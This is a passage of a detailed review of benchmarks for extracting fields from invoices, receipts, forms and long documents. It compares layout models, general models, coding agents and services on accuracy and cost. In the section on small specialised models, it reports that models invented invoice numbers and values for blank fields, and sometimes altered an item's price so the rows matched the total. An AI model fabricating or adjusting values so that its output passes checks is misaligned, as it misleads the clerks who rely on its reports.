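The first figure, 91.86%, appears to be mislabelled. Sánchez and Cuervo-Londoño report it as the classifier's overall precision. Precision on the six known layouts ranged from 93.15% to 98.47%, with a mean of 96.06%. Including the 67.20% for layout 7 lowers the mean to 91.94%, close to the overall figure. The classifier was therefore better on known layouts than the comparison implies, and its precision fell by about 29 points on the new one instead of 25.

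The studies also used different unseen layouts, number 7 for the classifier and numbers 3, 5 and 6 for the general models. The classifier had trained on those three layouts and scored 97.82%, 98.19% and 98.47% on them, higher than either general model. One study counted by word and the other by field, so small gaps between their scores mean little. But when given no examples, Gemini had a precision of 81.27% and Mistral-small 76.59%, both well below the classifier's lowest score on a layout it had trained on. A company whose suppliers never changed would have had good reason to keep the classifier.

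A support vector machine is also a weak stand-in for modern purpose-built systems. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices through Named Entity Recognition with Transformers*, Salgado and Sánchez (2023) trained a transformer on 4,000 IDSEM invoices from five electricity companies. It reached 99.3% overall accuracy on 1,000 more invoices from the same companies, although its F1 for the electricity tax was only 41%. They did not test it on an unseen layout, so the study does not show how much its accuracy would drop on one.

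The invoices are synthetic. Every invoice in a layout follows the same template, which favours a classifier on layouts it has seen. There are no poor scans, handwriting or stamps, and the clean text makes the task easier for every system.

### Stronger purpose-built models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *VRDU*, a benchmark built mostly by Google researchers, tested four layout-aware transformers on real documents. One set contains 1,915 forms that foreign agents file with the US government, in three layouts. In the mixed test, all three layouts appear in both the training and the test data. In the unseen test, the models train on two layouts and face the third. These are the F1 scores after training on 200 forms:

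| Model | Mixed layouts | Unseen layout | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 87.94% | 70.47% | 17.5 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 89.19% | 72.03% | 17.2 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 89.77% | 62.58% | 27.2 |
| FormNet | 90.51% | 77.29% | 13.2 |

Layout overfitting thus affects newer models as well as old classifiers. LayoutLMv3, the latest of the three LayoutLM versions, had the largest drop. Training on more forms helped, even though they came from the same two layouts. FormNet's score on the unseen layout rose from 50.53% after training on 10 forms to 77.29% after 200.

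The results were very different on the other VRDU set, which contains 641 invoices and receipts for political advertising in many layouts. When Wang and colleagues tested the same models on layouts missing from the training data, F1 fell by less than one point for all four. The scores were low, at 42% to 47%, because the models handled line items badly. When every type of field was weighted equally, F1 was about 85% and fell by no more than 1.5 points. The most likely explanation for the small drops is that the training documents already covered many layouts, although the new layouts may also have closely resembled those in the training data.

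Other studies partly support this. CloudScan, trained on invoices from thousands of senders, lost only five F1 points on new layouts. Mehra and colleagues' receipt model did much worse on new creditors, especially at finding the creditor's name, even though their collection included hundreds of creditors. A model can memorize the names of familiar creditors, but this doesn't help it find the name of a new one.

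In the DocILE benchmark, Šimsa and colleagues grouped the test documents by how many training documents had the same layout. They give these results for RoBERTa, a language model that uses only the text:

| Training documents with the same layout | F1, fields outside line items | F1, line items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.598 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.620 | 0.568 |
| 4 or more | 0.742 | 0.756 |

Training on a few documents with the same layout seems to have helped with single fields but not with line items. But the three groups contain different documents, and common layouts may simply be easier to read. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, though companies still train models on labelled pages in this way.

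### Why a few layouts teach position and broad pretraining helps

Suppose a company trains a model on invoices from two suppliers, and both print the total at the bottom right, next to the words "Total due". The model can get every training invoice right by relying on the position, the words or both. If a third supplier prints its bank account number at the bottom right, a model that relies on position will return the account number as the total. With fifty more suppliers in the training data, position would no longer predict the total, but phrases such as "total due" and "amount payable" still would.

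Besides coordinates, a model can also use the words around a value as a shortcut, because they follow a fixed order in a fixed layout. This shortcut was available even to the support vector machine, which had no coordinates. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, FormNet failed to find the name of a TV station because the new layout labelled it "Station" instead of using the wording the model relied on.

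Broad pretraining exposes a model to many ways of expressing the same thing. The model can therefore connect "amount payable" with "total due" before anyone shows it an invoice, and it has less to learn from the examples in a prompt. Prompting also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so two or three sample layouts can't overwrite what it learned earlier.

DocILE offers some evidence that pretraining on general text is at least as useful as pretraining on business documents. A RoBERTa model with ordinary pretraining had an F1 of 0.664 on single fields after training on the benchmark. A version pretrained from scratch on 932,000 business documents scored 0.645, and the two tied on line items. A longer or better-tuned pretraining run on the business documents might have changed the order.

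But pretraining is not enough to prevent overfitting. The LayoutLM models were also pretrained at large scale, and still lost 17 to 27 points after training on only two layouts.

### Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Problem Solved?* (Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst, 2025) compared general-purpose models with fine-tuned layout models on VRDU's registration forms. For the fine-tuned models, "known" means that the training forms had the same layout as the test forms.

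| Model | F1, known layout | F1, unseen layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, page images | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5, page images | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| ERNIE-Layout, fine-tuned | 0.663 | 0.397 |
| LayoutLMv3, fine-tuned | 0.603 | 0.194 |

The gap on unseen layouts is very large, but Colakoglu and colleagues' fine-tuned models look unusually weak. Wang and colleagues' LayoutLMv3 scored 0.909 on a known layout after training on 200 forms and 0.725 after training on 10. Their best model, FormNet, scored 0.921 on a known layout and 0.773 on an unseen one. Compared with these scores, GPT-4o with page images does about as well on known layouts and scores about 0.12 higher on unseen ones. The comparison is rough because Colakoglu and colleagues accepted any answer at least 80% similar to the true value, while Wang and colleagues used separate matching rules for dates,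 prices and other data types.

The general models' steady scores are also less impressive than they look. Nobody had trained these models on either group of forms, so the distinction between "known" and "unseen" does not apply to them. Their similar scores on both groups show that the two were about equally hard.

Worked examples lowered performance, the opposite of their effect in the electricity study. Average F1 for three text-only models fell from 0.650 with no examples to 0.580 with five. The examples contained plain text, whereas the test documents included word coordinates, a mismatch that Colakoglu and colleagues list as a limitation. A company would need to test its own prompt to know whether adding examples helps.

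*The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst, 2026) compares models small enough to run on one modest graphics card. Arctic-TILT, a specialised layout model, gave exactly the right value for 92% of the fields it answered in a set of confidentiality agreements that its developers had fine-tuned it on. It scored 65% on the VRDU registration forms, which it had not trained on. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that works from page images, scored about 71% on the same forms without being given any examples. NuExtract, a vision-language model specialised for extraction but not for these forms, scored 78%.

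Contracts and forms differ in more than layout, so Arctic-TILT's score fell more than it would on documents from a new supplier. The same study shows why companies train models on their own documents. Walser and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on the agreements raised the score about 15 points above that of the best pipeline without it, although some test agreements were probably in Arctic-TILT's training data.

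A fine-tuned general model may keep more of its ability to handle unfamiliar layouts. In *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters reached an F1 of 93.65% on the researchers' own documents. The untuned version scored 86.43%, and an untuned model with 72 billion parameters scored 86.98%. The paper reports a fairly small gap between the tuned and untuned models on public datasets with other layouts, and concludes that the tuned model did not overfit.

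In *Information Extraction from Visually Rich Documents using LLM-based Organization of Documents*, Bhattacharyya, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) agree that trained extraction models transfer poorly to new formats, but argue that language models also struggle with layout clues, especially in unfamiliar formats. They work at Amazon and were presenting their own method as a remedy, but the poor zero-shot results on the multi-column electricity bills fit their argument.

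### When test invoices may be in the training data

Developers train general-purpose models on large amounts of text and images from the web, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. If the training data includes a public benchmark, the model may already have seen a layout that researchers call unseen. It might have memorised particular answers, or learned the layout and the dataset's names for its fields. Either would raise its score without making it better at reading a new supplier's invoices.

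The size of the effect depends on how much of the test the model has already met. If a share *c* of the test documents was in the training data, and the model scores *a* on those and *b* on the rest, the measured score is:

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

Suppose a model scores 99% on familiar invoices and 90% on new ones. If a fifth of the test invoices are familiar, the measured score is 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 90% = 91.8%.

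IDSEM has been available online since 2022, and Gómez and Sánchez used the part with public labels. They did not check whether either model had trained on it. Gemini's zero-shot F1 of 78% makes it unlikely that the model had memorised most of the answers. It may still have had some familiarity with the layouts, and worked examples could have helped it use that familiarity. A test on layout 7 would reduce this risk and compare the general models with the classifier on the same unseen layout. The labels for layout 7 are not public, but Sánchez and Cuervo-Londoño evidently had access to them.

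Šimsa and colleagues set stricter rules for DocILE, keeping the test labels private and banning models pretrained on other document collections. The ban excludes the standard LayoutLMv3, which had the best score in their paper. That model had trained on a collection from the same public archive that supplied nearly half of DocILE's labelled documents, so familiar pages may partly explain its lead. The ban would probably also exclude most commercial general-purpose models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. A company that wants a cleaner test can use its own recent invoices, if neither it nor its suppliers have put them online.

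## Public tests on invoices and receipts

Public benchmarks mostly compare systems on one fixed set of invoices or receipts. They show less than the layout experiments about how a system will handle documents from new suppliers, but they help a company choose a model and decide whether to send it page images or text.

### When page images beat converted text

*Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose models at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. Each model worked from the page image in one run and from Markdown text in another. The text came from Docling, a free program that analyses a page's layout and converts its contents. The prompts contained no worked examples.

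The documents were 500 clean synthetic invoices, 350 scanned invoices from the archives of the tobacco industry, and 1,000 scanned receipts from a 2019 competition. These are the percentages of fields each model got right:

| Model | Clean invoices, image | Clean invoices, text | Scanned invoices, image | Scanned invoices, text | Receipts, image | Receipts, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.50 | 85.14 | 92.71 | 63.94 | 87.46 | 46.54 |
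| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.55 | 84.13 | 92.07 | 62.70 | 82.15 | 47.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 95.70 | 84.88 | 91.64 | 61.70 | 85.34 | 44.69 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 96.03 | 84.89 | 88.01 | 64.03 | 69.21 | 42.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.31 | 84.88 | 86.88 | 55.99 | 53.92 | 32.59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 86.45 | 85.45 | 80.61 | 55.29 | 58.08 | 37.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.66 | 84.91 | 82.09 | 61.21 | 66.91 | 41.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.69 | 84.59 | 76.02 | 55.43 | 53.79 | 36.69 |

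On clean invoices, Gemma 3 12B did equally well with images or text, and Gemma 3 4B did far better with text. These results are exceptions to the paper's conclusion that images work better than text across all datasets and models.

All eight models scored between 84% and 86% on the text of clean invoices, although they differ greatly in size and ability. This suggests that Docling's conversion limits the scores, because no model can recover a value from the text if Docling drops or garbles it. Images therefore give better results when the model reads the page better than Docling does, which the smallest Gemma could not do on these invoices. The gap is wider on poor scans. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points higher with images than with text on clean invoices, 29 points higher on scanned invoices and 41 points higher on receipts.

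Whether a model scores higher on text or on images can depend on the OCR program. In the AWS test described earlier, Nova Pro scored higher on text. In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the same model at the software company SAP on about 1,000 real business documents in many languages. There it scored higher on images, with an F1 of 71.5% against 66.9% on text. The whole difference came from supply-chain documents. On finance documents, Nova Pro scored 65.1% with either input.

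Among the other models in the SAP study, the better input varied. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.8% on images and 74.1% on text, while Pixtral Large scored 63.1% on images and 73.3% on text. The two inputs also led to different mistakes. In one document, a model working from text returned a quantity of 12 instead of 3 because the OCR output had not clearly separated two rows. A model working from an image misread the part number KL-840I as KL-8401.

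Berghaus and colleagues saw the second kind of mistake in IBANs (international bank account numbers), where models confused zeros with the letters O and U. Software can catch most misread IBANs because each one contains two check digits calculated from the rest. Supplier part numbers usually have no check digits.

A company would have to test its own OCR program and model together. It should probably also spend time on the prompt, because clearer instructions and field descriptions raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's image score in the SAP study by 2.1 points, almost as much as the 2.7-point difference between image and text scores.

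Some of the Fraunhofer scores may reflect the marking method more than the models' accuracy. GPT-5 mini got 96% of fields right on clean invoices but only 54% on receipts, where it scored below the smaller GPT-5 nano. The receipt fields include the company's name and address, and the researchers required an exact match after tidying dates and spaces. A model that punctuates addresses differently from the reference could lose many points.

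### An extraction service against Docling and rules

*Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) compares a Docling pipeline with LlamaExtract, a service from LlamaIndex. The pipeline uses rules to map the converted page to invoice fields, while LlamaExtract has a language model fill in a schema. Most of the team work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

| Measure | LlamaExtract | Docling pipeline |
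|---|---|---|
| Fields right | 94% | 63% |
| Line-item fields right | 91% | 58% |
| Consistency checks passed | 93% | 80% |
| Time per page | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cost efficiency, as rated by the researchers | Medium | High |

The test used 102 invoices in several languages, including some that the researchers had rotated. The 31-point gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few documents, but its cause is harder to tell. Docling converts pages and has no built-in way to identify which date is the due date, so the 63% depends heavily on the mapping rules, which the paper describes only briefly. The pipeline found 90% of invoice numbers but only 60% of tax and net amounts. LlamaExtract had more help, since the researchers' software chose a parsing strategy for each invoice and translated foreign-language ones into English first.

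The result is good evidence that a service built on a language model can beat a simple set of rules. It provides little evidence about trained invoice readers such as Google's or Microsoft's, which the study didn't include. The cost ratings don't include prices, so readers can't use them to calculate total cost.

### Rules and examples for sorting receipt items

Once software has read a receipt, a company may want each item assigned to an expense category. *Analysis of LLM Performance on AWS Bedrock* (2026) covers only this second step. The researchers had four models on Amazon's Bedrock service sort 389 items from Australian receipts, already in text form, into 26 categories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.2% right, Claude 4 Sonnet 84.8%, Mixtral 8x7B 69.4% and Mistral 7B 59.6%.

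All four models are now old, and the ranking has little practical value. The second half of the study has aged better. It kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet and varied the prompt, with one call per receipt:

| Prompt | Items right | Cost per 1,000 calls | Calls per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original categories, no examples | 90.2% | $3.95 | 253 |
| Revised categories, no examples | 90.5% | $4.16 | 240 |
| Revised categories and rules, no examples | 93.1% | $8.74 | 114 |
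| Revised categories, rules and examples | 92.3% | $10.67 | 94 |

The rules settled borderline cases, for instance by putting anything refrigerated under chilled food. Adding them doubled the cost and produced about ten more correct answers. Adding examples as well raised the cost by another 22% and produced three fewer correct answers, too small a difference to show that examples do harm. In the electricity-bill study, examples showed the models conventions that the prompt had left out, but here the rules had already stated the conventions.

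The rules are probably worth their cost, although the plain prompt looks best per dollar. They added $4.58 per 1,000 receipts. Every receipt has at least one item, so an improvement of 2.6 percentage points would prevent at least 26 errors per 1,000 receipts, at no more than 18 cents each. Having a clerk correct an error would probably cost more.

This estimate is optimistic because the researchers revised the categories and wrote the rules after seeing which of these items caused trouble. New receipts would be a fairer test of the rules. The results also varied by category, with accuracy rising from 78% to 100% on chilled food but falling from 70% to 57% on drinks.

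### Reading a page and choosing a value

A model can transcribe a page well and still put the wrong number under "total". Nanonets' *IDP Core Bench* scores the two abilities separately on about 2,000 invoices, receipts, forms and handwritten documents. It also tests tables and questions about a document's contents, and averages the four results. Nanonets sells document-reading models of its own, including OCR2+ in this selection:

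| Model | Field extraction | OCR | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.1 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5 | 73.7 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.1 | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.8 | 82.8 | 89.6 |
| Nanonets OCR2+ | 86.4 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.7 | 69.1 | 84.4 |
| GLM-OCR | 83.5 | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.1 | 74.0 | 55.0 |

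Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best OCR score and the best overall score, but five models score higher on extraction. GPT-5.4 is second overall but scores lower on extraction than the much older GPT-4.1. The overall score includes answering questions about charts, so it is less useful than the extraction score for choosing a model to read invoices.

Some entries look like technical failures. Gemma 4 E4B reads as well as Claude Opus 4.6, so its extraction score of 11.1 probably reflects answers in the wrong format. Gemma 3 12B scores zero on every task in the full table, but it got 82% of fields right on the Fraunhofer team's scanned invoices. The overall scores of the top two models are about two points higher than the average of their four columns.

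In the article that introduces the benchmark, Nanonets recommends OCR2+ for high volumes. It costs $10 per 1,000 pages, compared with $28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On extraction, OCR2+ came eighth, just ahead of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open general-purpose model that scored 86.0. Nanonets also acknowledges that cheaper general-purpose models match expensive ones on extraction, which weakens the case for buying a specialised model.

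The article reports that every model scored between 80% and 84% on handwritten forms and made up names and dates for blank fields. A company that processes forms with many optional fields should expect such errors and include blank fields in its own test.

### Small specialised models

Several developers now offer document models with around a billion parameters or fewer, small enough to run cheaply on a company's own hardware. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, compared some of them with much larger general models. The team, at Zhejiang University, collected 10,656 real receipts, tickets and hotel bills and kept 2,000 for testing. The benchmark has 19 fields. Some require copying printed text, some require inference, such as working out the currency from an address, and one holds the line items. These are F1 scores:

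| Model | Overall | Printed text | Inferred values | Line items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.795 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.637 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.871 | 0.578 |
| GPT-5 | 0.708 | 0.730 | 0.871 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, not fine-tuned | 0.655 | 0.666 | 0.794 | 0.479 |
| PaddleOCR-VL (0.9 billion parameters) | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.807 | 0.475 |
| DeepSeek-OCR (3 billion parameters) | 0.396 | 0.369 | 0.552 | 0.364 |

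PaddleOCR-VL nearly matched a general model about nine times its size, but neither specialised reader came close to GPT-5. The best system overall was a fine-tuned general model, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were slightly better at inferring values. The fine-tuned model was trained on more than 8,000 labelled receipts from the same collection, so it was fitted to the annotators' habits as well as the task, and its lead would probably shrink on a company's own receipts.

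The models also made different kinds of errors. A smaller fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters left out 849 values and invented 248. Gemini 3 Pro invented 516, often supplying a plausible invoice number when the receipt had none. Occasionally a model, usually Gemini, changed an item's price so that the rows added up to the total. This is a serious problem for the arithmetic checks described earlier. If a model returned a false price for the copper pipes that made the piping invoice balance, the invoice would pass the sum check, and the error could be found only by checking that price against the quantity and unit price.

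A different test can reverse the ranking of the same models. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines documents from existing public datasets in 11 areas of use. The untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which trailed GPT-5 by five points on the Zhejiang receipts, averaged 79.1% on this test, well above GPT-5's 67.6% and close to Gemini 3 Pro's 82.4%. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but the choice of documents could explain the reversal without any favouritism. No model scored above 53.9% on commercial documents.

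Alibaba has also published the strongest result for a very small model. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that beat every general and specialised model in the comparison on four extraction benchmarks. Its developers trained it on both page reading and field extraction, using five larger models as teachers. PaddleOCR-VL is designed mainly to transcribe pages, which may explain why it did less well at extracting fields.

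Training on a single document type can produce very high scores that don't carry over. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the insurer John Hancock fine-tuned small general models on 2,998 synthetic bank cheques and tested them on 750 more. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.983, against 0.928 for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The gap was much larger when counted by document, with the Qwen model getting all four fields right on 88.4% of cheques and GPT-5 on 41.7%.

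Dates caused much of the gap, because the commercial models tended to return every date-like string on the cheque, while the fine-tuned model had learned to copy only the relevant one. Patel and colleagues tried five changes to GPT-4.1's prompt and gained only about two points on dates. The fine-tuned model had also learned to give the year as 2024, the year on every training cheque. When the researchers tested it on 400 cheques from an Indian dataset, it read every date as 06/05/2024, and its F1 fell to 0.593.

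The same team fine-tuned models on insurance application forms. The small Qwen model got 92.7% of fields right, and GPT-4.1 got 76.8%. Nearly all of this difference came from nine checkbox fields. On the 22 ordinary text fields, the fine-tuned models and GPT-4.1 were within one percentage point of each other. A company whose forms have no checkboxes might gain very little from the same training.

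### How late-2026 models change the picture

The best models now score close to the maximum on older tests of page reading. On the widely used OmniDocBench, OvisOCR3 scores 96.74, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.83 for another model of the same size. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a harder test of 4,317 pages, in which one serious error, such as a changed amount, takes at least ten points off an otherwise perfect page. The best document parser scored 90.1, and the best general model working directly from images scored 85.7. The team works at LlamaIndex, which sells a parser.

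Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), also at LlamaIndex, report the newest extraction scores in *ExtractBench Pro*. They note that many systems now score above 95% on most existing extraction benchmarks, so they built a test of 100 deliberately difficult documents, most of them long. Claude Opus 5.5, running as an agent that could write and execute code, extracted 61 without an error. GPT-6 Astra, run the same way, extracted 59, LlamaExtract's most thorough setting 56, and two Gemini agents 46 and 40.

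These results overturn several older findings. Gemini models led every dataset in the Fraunhofer test, but Claude and GPT models now lead on the hardest documents. Gemma 3 4B did very poorly on clean invoices, which Berghaus and colleagues took as a sign that small models can't handle complex pages. Qwen3.5-4B and OvisOCR3 are no larger and extract fields well, so that limit was specific to the models of 2025.

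The advantage of giving a model page images instead of converted text is also in doubt. It was found using a converter that lost about 15% of the values on clean invoices, and the best parsers now read pages more accurately than general models do. Giving a current model text from one of these parsers might well work better than giving it the image. Neither LlamaIndex benchmark tests this on ordinary invoices, so a company would have to try both methods.

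Invented values are a more persistent problem. Models from several developers invented values in the electricity-bill study, on the Nanonets forms and on the Zhejiang receipts. These models predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may invent fewer.

### Old documents, wrong labels and missing company rules

The receipts in the Fraunhofer test have been public since 2019, and Berghaus and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on all three datasets. The tobacco companies' invoices have realistic stamps and handwriting, but a supplier today is more likely to email a PDF. Synthetic invoices and cheques are too tidy. The Zhejiang team collected real receipts but checked each one for legibility, whereas an accounts department also has to process documents that are hard to read.

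Wrong labels limit how precisely a test can measure a good system. Berghaus and colleagues had to correct inconsistent field names in 14 documents. The Zhejiang team rejected any batch of labels in which a field fell below 97% accuracy in a sample, and reached 98.7% on average. If errors were spread at random across 19 fields per receipt, about 78% of receipts (0.987¹⁹) would have every label right, and a system that made no mistakes would appear to fail on the other 22%. Labelling errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably below 22%, but the measured rate of perfect extraction would still be too low.

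None of these tests includes a company's account list, past decisions or approval rules. The Bedrock study comes closest with its expense categories, but about 20 of its 389 items had more than one reasonable answer. Iced coffee, for example, could count as a drink or as chilled food. The researchers accepted only one answer for each item, whereas a company would follow its own accounting policy.

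## Tests on long documents, large schemas and repeated runs

Most of the tests described so far used short documents and fairly small schemas. Companies also process account statements with hundreds of rows and tax forms with hundreds of boxes, and they need a system that gets the same kind of document right every time.

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name ExtractBench. The software company Contextual AI published one, mainly about large schemas, in February 2026. LlamaIndex published the other in July, and it covers long documents as well.

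### Contextual AI's test with 369 fields

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues at Contextual AI (2026) collected 35 documents of five types and wrote one schema for each type. They sent every document to six models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They requested valid JSON in the prompt but did not enforce it, and they scored an invalid output as wrong on every field.

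| Document type | Documents | Average pages | Schema fields | Valid outputs | Fields right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 5 | 3 | 12 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 10 | 137 | 13 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 6 | 42 | 16 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 7 | 3 | 31 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Companies' financial filings | 7 | 60 | 369 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

In total, 107 of 210 outputs were valid (51%), and the models got 4.6% of fields right. The 4.6% is misleading because the seven filings contain 84% of all the fields. Without the filings, the models got 28.0% of fields right. Weighting the five document types equally gives a score of 21.6%.

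The scoring is also strict with lists. Nearly all the outputs for sports results were valid, but a nested list of athletes could fail because of its structure even when most of its values were right.

Ferguson and colleagues report 72.9% accuracy on the valid outputs alone, but by their own counts, 844 of the 1,874 schema fields in the 107 valid outputs passed, or 45%. They may have averaged the scores differently. Both figures overstate the models' accuracy, because the valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents.

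The 103 invalid outputs had several causes:

- 41 replies were empty, 36 of them from the two GPT models.
- 31 had a stray comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON forbids.
- 20 were credit agreements that exceeded Claude's page limit for PDFs.
- 9 broke off partway through.
- 2 involved documents too long for the model to take in.

A few lines of code can remove a stray comma. Twenty of the 31 comma errors were in the financial filings, so almost half of the filing outputs might have loaded after this repair, though their values could still have been wrong. With a more lenient parser, up to 66% of all outputs would have been valid.

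### Why constrained decoding lowered validity

Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts with each provider's version of constrained decoding, which lets a model write only what the schema permits and so should prevent stray commas. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, or 37% of attempts.

Most of the losses occurred because the providers refused a schema before the models began to write. The providers support only part of the JSON Schema notation and refuse schemas they consider too complex. All three refused the résumé schema, which removed 26 outputs that had previously been valid. The Claude models now succeeded only on sports results and lost another seven outputs on research papers, probably for the same reason. The overall drop was 30 rather than 33 because the GPT and Gemini models went from 64 valid outputs to 67 on the other document types.

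When the provider accepted the schema, constrained decoding seems to have helped more often than it hurt. All four GPT and Gemini models did better with it on research papers, where GPT-5.2 rose from 6% to 51%. On credit agreements, GPT-5.2 improved slightly, but GPT-5's score fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. The researchers also suggest that following a complicated grammar may leave a model less capacity for reading the document.

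LlamaIndex's later benchmark supports this reading. It includes 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields, including US tax returns with over 1,300. Qwen3.6 35B, an open model that LlamaIndex ran on its own servers with constrained decoding, returned an output for all 35 and reached an F1 of 87.8%. Part of that score is easy to get, because a tax return leaves many boxes blank and a correct blank counts as a right answer. Still, a general-purpose model can now process schemas of this size, though Contextual AI's 0% might suggest otherwise.

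### LlamaIndex's results by document length

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types, totaling 4,869 pages. They classed documents of up to 10 pages as short, 11 to 50 as medium, and more than 50 as long. A system scored zero on any document for which it returned nothing.

The systems fall into three groups. Some are models that received the document and schema in a single call. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which a model can open files, write programs and run them. LlamaExtract and Reducto Deep Extract are commercial extraction services. The table gives F1 in percent and the average cost in US cents per page for a selection:

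| System | Short | Medium | Long | Overall | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 93.6 | 27.8 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, single call | 93.1 | 84.8 | 26.8 | 87.3 | not priced |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 16.2 |
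| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective | 90.8 | 80.1 | 69.2 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, single call | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 79.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, single call | 77.4 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 74.9 | 0.2 |

When used in a single call, the models did much worse on long documents, mostly because they left out rows. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% on long documents but a recall of 26.5%. On tables with more than a thousand rows, its F1 was 1.5%.

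Output limits explain some of this. If a model can write at most 64,000 tokens and each invoice row takes about 35 tokens in JSON, the model can return about 1,800 rows. The longest list in LlamaIndex's benchmark has 26,725 rows, which would take about 935,000 tokens.

Gemini returned nothing for any of the 35 documents with very large schemas, many of which are short or medium-length, so length doesn't fully explain its low scores. The long-document scores are less certain than the others because there are only 20 such documents, and three of them are degraded copies of originals elsewhere in the benchmark.

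The most relevant result for an accounts department comes from 17 short invoices, receipts and purchase orders. Claude Code scored 99.2% on these, Codex 98.2%, Agentic Plus 97.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6 35B 97.1% each. With so few documents, these differences mean little. Agentic Plus cost 8.3 cents a page on short documents and Gemini 1.2 cents, so a company with ordinary invoices would pay about seven times as much for Agentic Plus with no clear gain in accuracy.

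### Cost and grounding

The overall costs also depend heavily on document length. Coding agents do a certain amount of work on every document, however short, so short documents cost more per page. Codex cost 35.8 cents a page on short documents and 4.3 cents on long ones, while Agentic Plus cost 8.3 and 7.5 cents. Codex and Claude Code were both cheaper than Agentic Plus on long documents, but less accurate.

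The published average costs per page give every document equal weight, and two-thirds of the documents are short. Weighting each length class by its number of pages would lower Codex's average to about 12 cents a page and leave Agentic Plus's at just under 8 cents. A company can estimate its own costs better from the figures for documents of its typical length.

Zhang and colleagues also measured grounding, which lets a clerk find an extracted value on the page. A system earned credit only if both the value and its location were correct. Agentic Plus scored highest, with an F1 of 84.9% for identifying the right page and 46.4% for marking the right words.

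The second test is strict. The overlap between the predicted box and the true box had to be at least half of the total area they cover together. If the boxes are the same size, a sideways shift of more than a third of their width fails. A clerk could probably still use many of the boxes that failed.

The single-call models and coding agents scored zero on grounding because they don't return locations by default and the prompts didn't ask for them. Adding a schema field for the supporting text would work around this, so the zeros are due to the test setup rather than the models' limits.

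### LlamaIndex's interest, and what its product contains

LlamaIndex announced the benchmark together with Agentic Plus, a new product tier that "debuts at the top of the board". The company has published the data and scoring code, so others can repeat the test, but some of its choices probably still helped its product.

One concern is how LlamaIndex built the answer key. For many of the real documents, it provisionally accepted a value if several extraction systems agreed on it, and people settled the disagreements. The announcement implies that LlamaIndex's own extractor was among these systems. If they all made the same mistake, it could have entered the key as the right answer. This risk doesn't apply to the 169 forms that people checked field by field, or to the synthetic lists, whose values LlamaIndex knew in advance.

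The main comparison also includes only small or inexpensive commercial models in a single call. The paper's appendix adds stronger ones. In a single call, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% at 6.9 cents a page, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 85.2% at 0.7 cents, close to LlamaExtract's cheapest tier on both accuracy and price.

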